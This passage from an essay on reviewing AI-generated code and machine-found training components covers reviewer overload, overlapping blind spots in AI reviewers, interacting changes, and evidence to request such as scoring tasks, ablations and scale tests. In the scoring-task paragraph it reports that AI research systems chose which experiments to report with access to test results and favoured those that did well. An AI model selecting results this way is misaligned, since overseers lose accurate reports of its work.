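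Neither rate measures how well people reviewed the code. A high acceptance rate could equally result from good changes or lenient reviewers. People undo a change only after noticing a problem and tracing it to its source, which is less likely when fewer of them read the code. He et al. acknowledge that both measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The rates would be especially poor measures for training components, because an optimizer that makes every model 1% worse doesn't cause a crash or give anyone an obvious reason to undo it.

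The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The typical change also grew from 35 to 61 lines. Before the target, about 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. By April 2026, there were about 310 pull requests for every 100 before, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review. These figures come from a single company that embraced AI early, so they may be unusual.

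Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in their GitHub data received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing of the rest.

People may take longer to review AI-generated code than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but changes labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

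Adding AI reviewers may help less than adding human reviewers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of research papers. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same point 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. If AI reviewers of code overlap as much, they are more likely than human reviewers to miss the same faults.

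Lion, a six-line optimizer, is comparatively easy to understand by reading. It has fixed inputs and outputs, no branches and no calls to other code, and many research groups have studied it. Even so, its original paper treated a rounded constant as equivalent to one that gives the optimizer a much longer memory.

Separate changes can also interact. Suppose a team using Lion switches from the average loss over 4,096 examples to the sum. This multiplies every gradient by 4,096 but doesn't alter any of Lion's signs, so training stays the same. Another engineer adds a line that scales any gradient with a norm above 1 down to 1. If norms are normally around 0.5 with the average loss, that line affects only unusual batches. With both changes, the norms are around 2,000, so the new line shrinks every batch's gradient to the same size, and batches with weak gradients count as much as those with strong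 ones. Two reviewers could each correctly approve one of the changes and still miss their combined effect, and a program with 200 changes has 19,900 pairs that could interact.

### What to ask for besides the code

In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 software practitioners, reviewers of AI-authored changes said they wanted credible evidence that the code works and a person accountable for it. The survey did not observe anyone reviewing. For a component found by search, much of that evidence is in the history of the search.

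Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much such a history helps. They had a language model look for four kinds of methodological fault in research that AI systems had done on their own. It was right 51% of the time when it saw only the finished paper, which is close to guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Human auditors might do better or worse, but they face the same problem, because researchers can leave discarded experiments out of a finished paper.

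Besides the code of a machine-found component, a reviewer should ask for the scoring task, the rejected candidates, ablations and tests at scale.

The description of the scoring task should include the data, model size, batch size, length of each run and measure of success, so that a reviewer can choose tests with different conditions. For example, FunSearch scored c12 on sets of 120 items, and Herrmann and Pallez found that it did worse than BestFit on sets of fewer than 90. The reviewer should also ask whether the final test data influenced the choice of winner. In both AI research systems that Luo and colleagues studied, the mechanism for choosing which experiments to report had access to the test results and tended to select experiments that did well on them.

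Readers can use the rejected candidates to estimate how much of the winner's lead could be luck. If 1,000 candidates are all exactly as good as AdamW and chance shifts each score by about 0.1 points, the best of them will still appear to beat AdamW by about 0.3 points. The rejected candidates may also include a simpler program that scores almost as well as the winner. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to find programs that predict how people and language models play a game, and analysed the simplest program that fitted the data well instead of the best-fitting one.

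For every line whose effect can't be determined by algebra, a reviewer should ask for an ablation, which is a training run with that line removed. Each ablation should be repeated several times so that the line's effect can be distinguished from the variation between runs. Lines that might depend on each other, like the clip and the arcsine in the program that became Lion, also need a run with both removed.

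Tests at scale should compare the component with a well-tuned AdamW at several model sizes, because a result at one size can't show whether an advantage shrinks as models grow. The largest test should be as close as possible to the planned use. If the planned model is too big to train twice, the reviewer can approve the component up to the largest size tested and require the team to keep a recent checkpoint and tested AdamW settings, so it can switch back to AdamW during the run.
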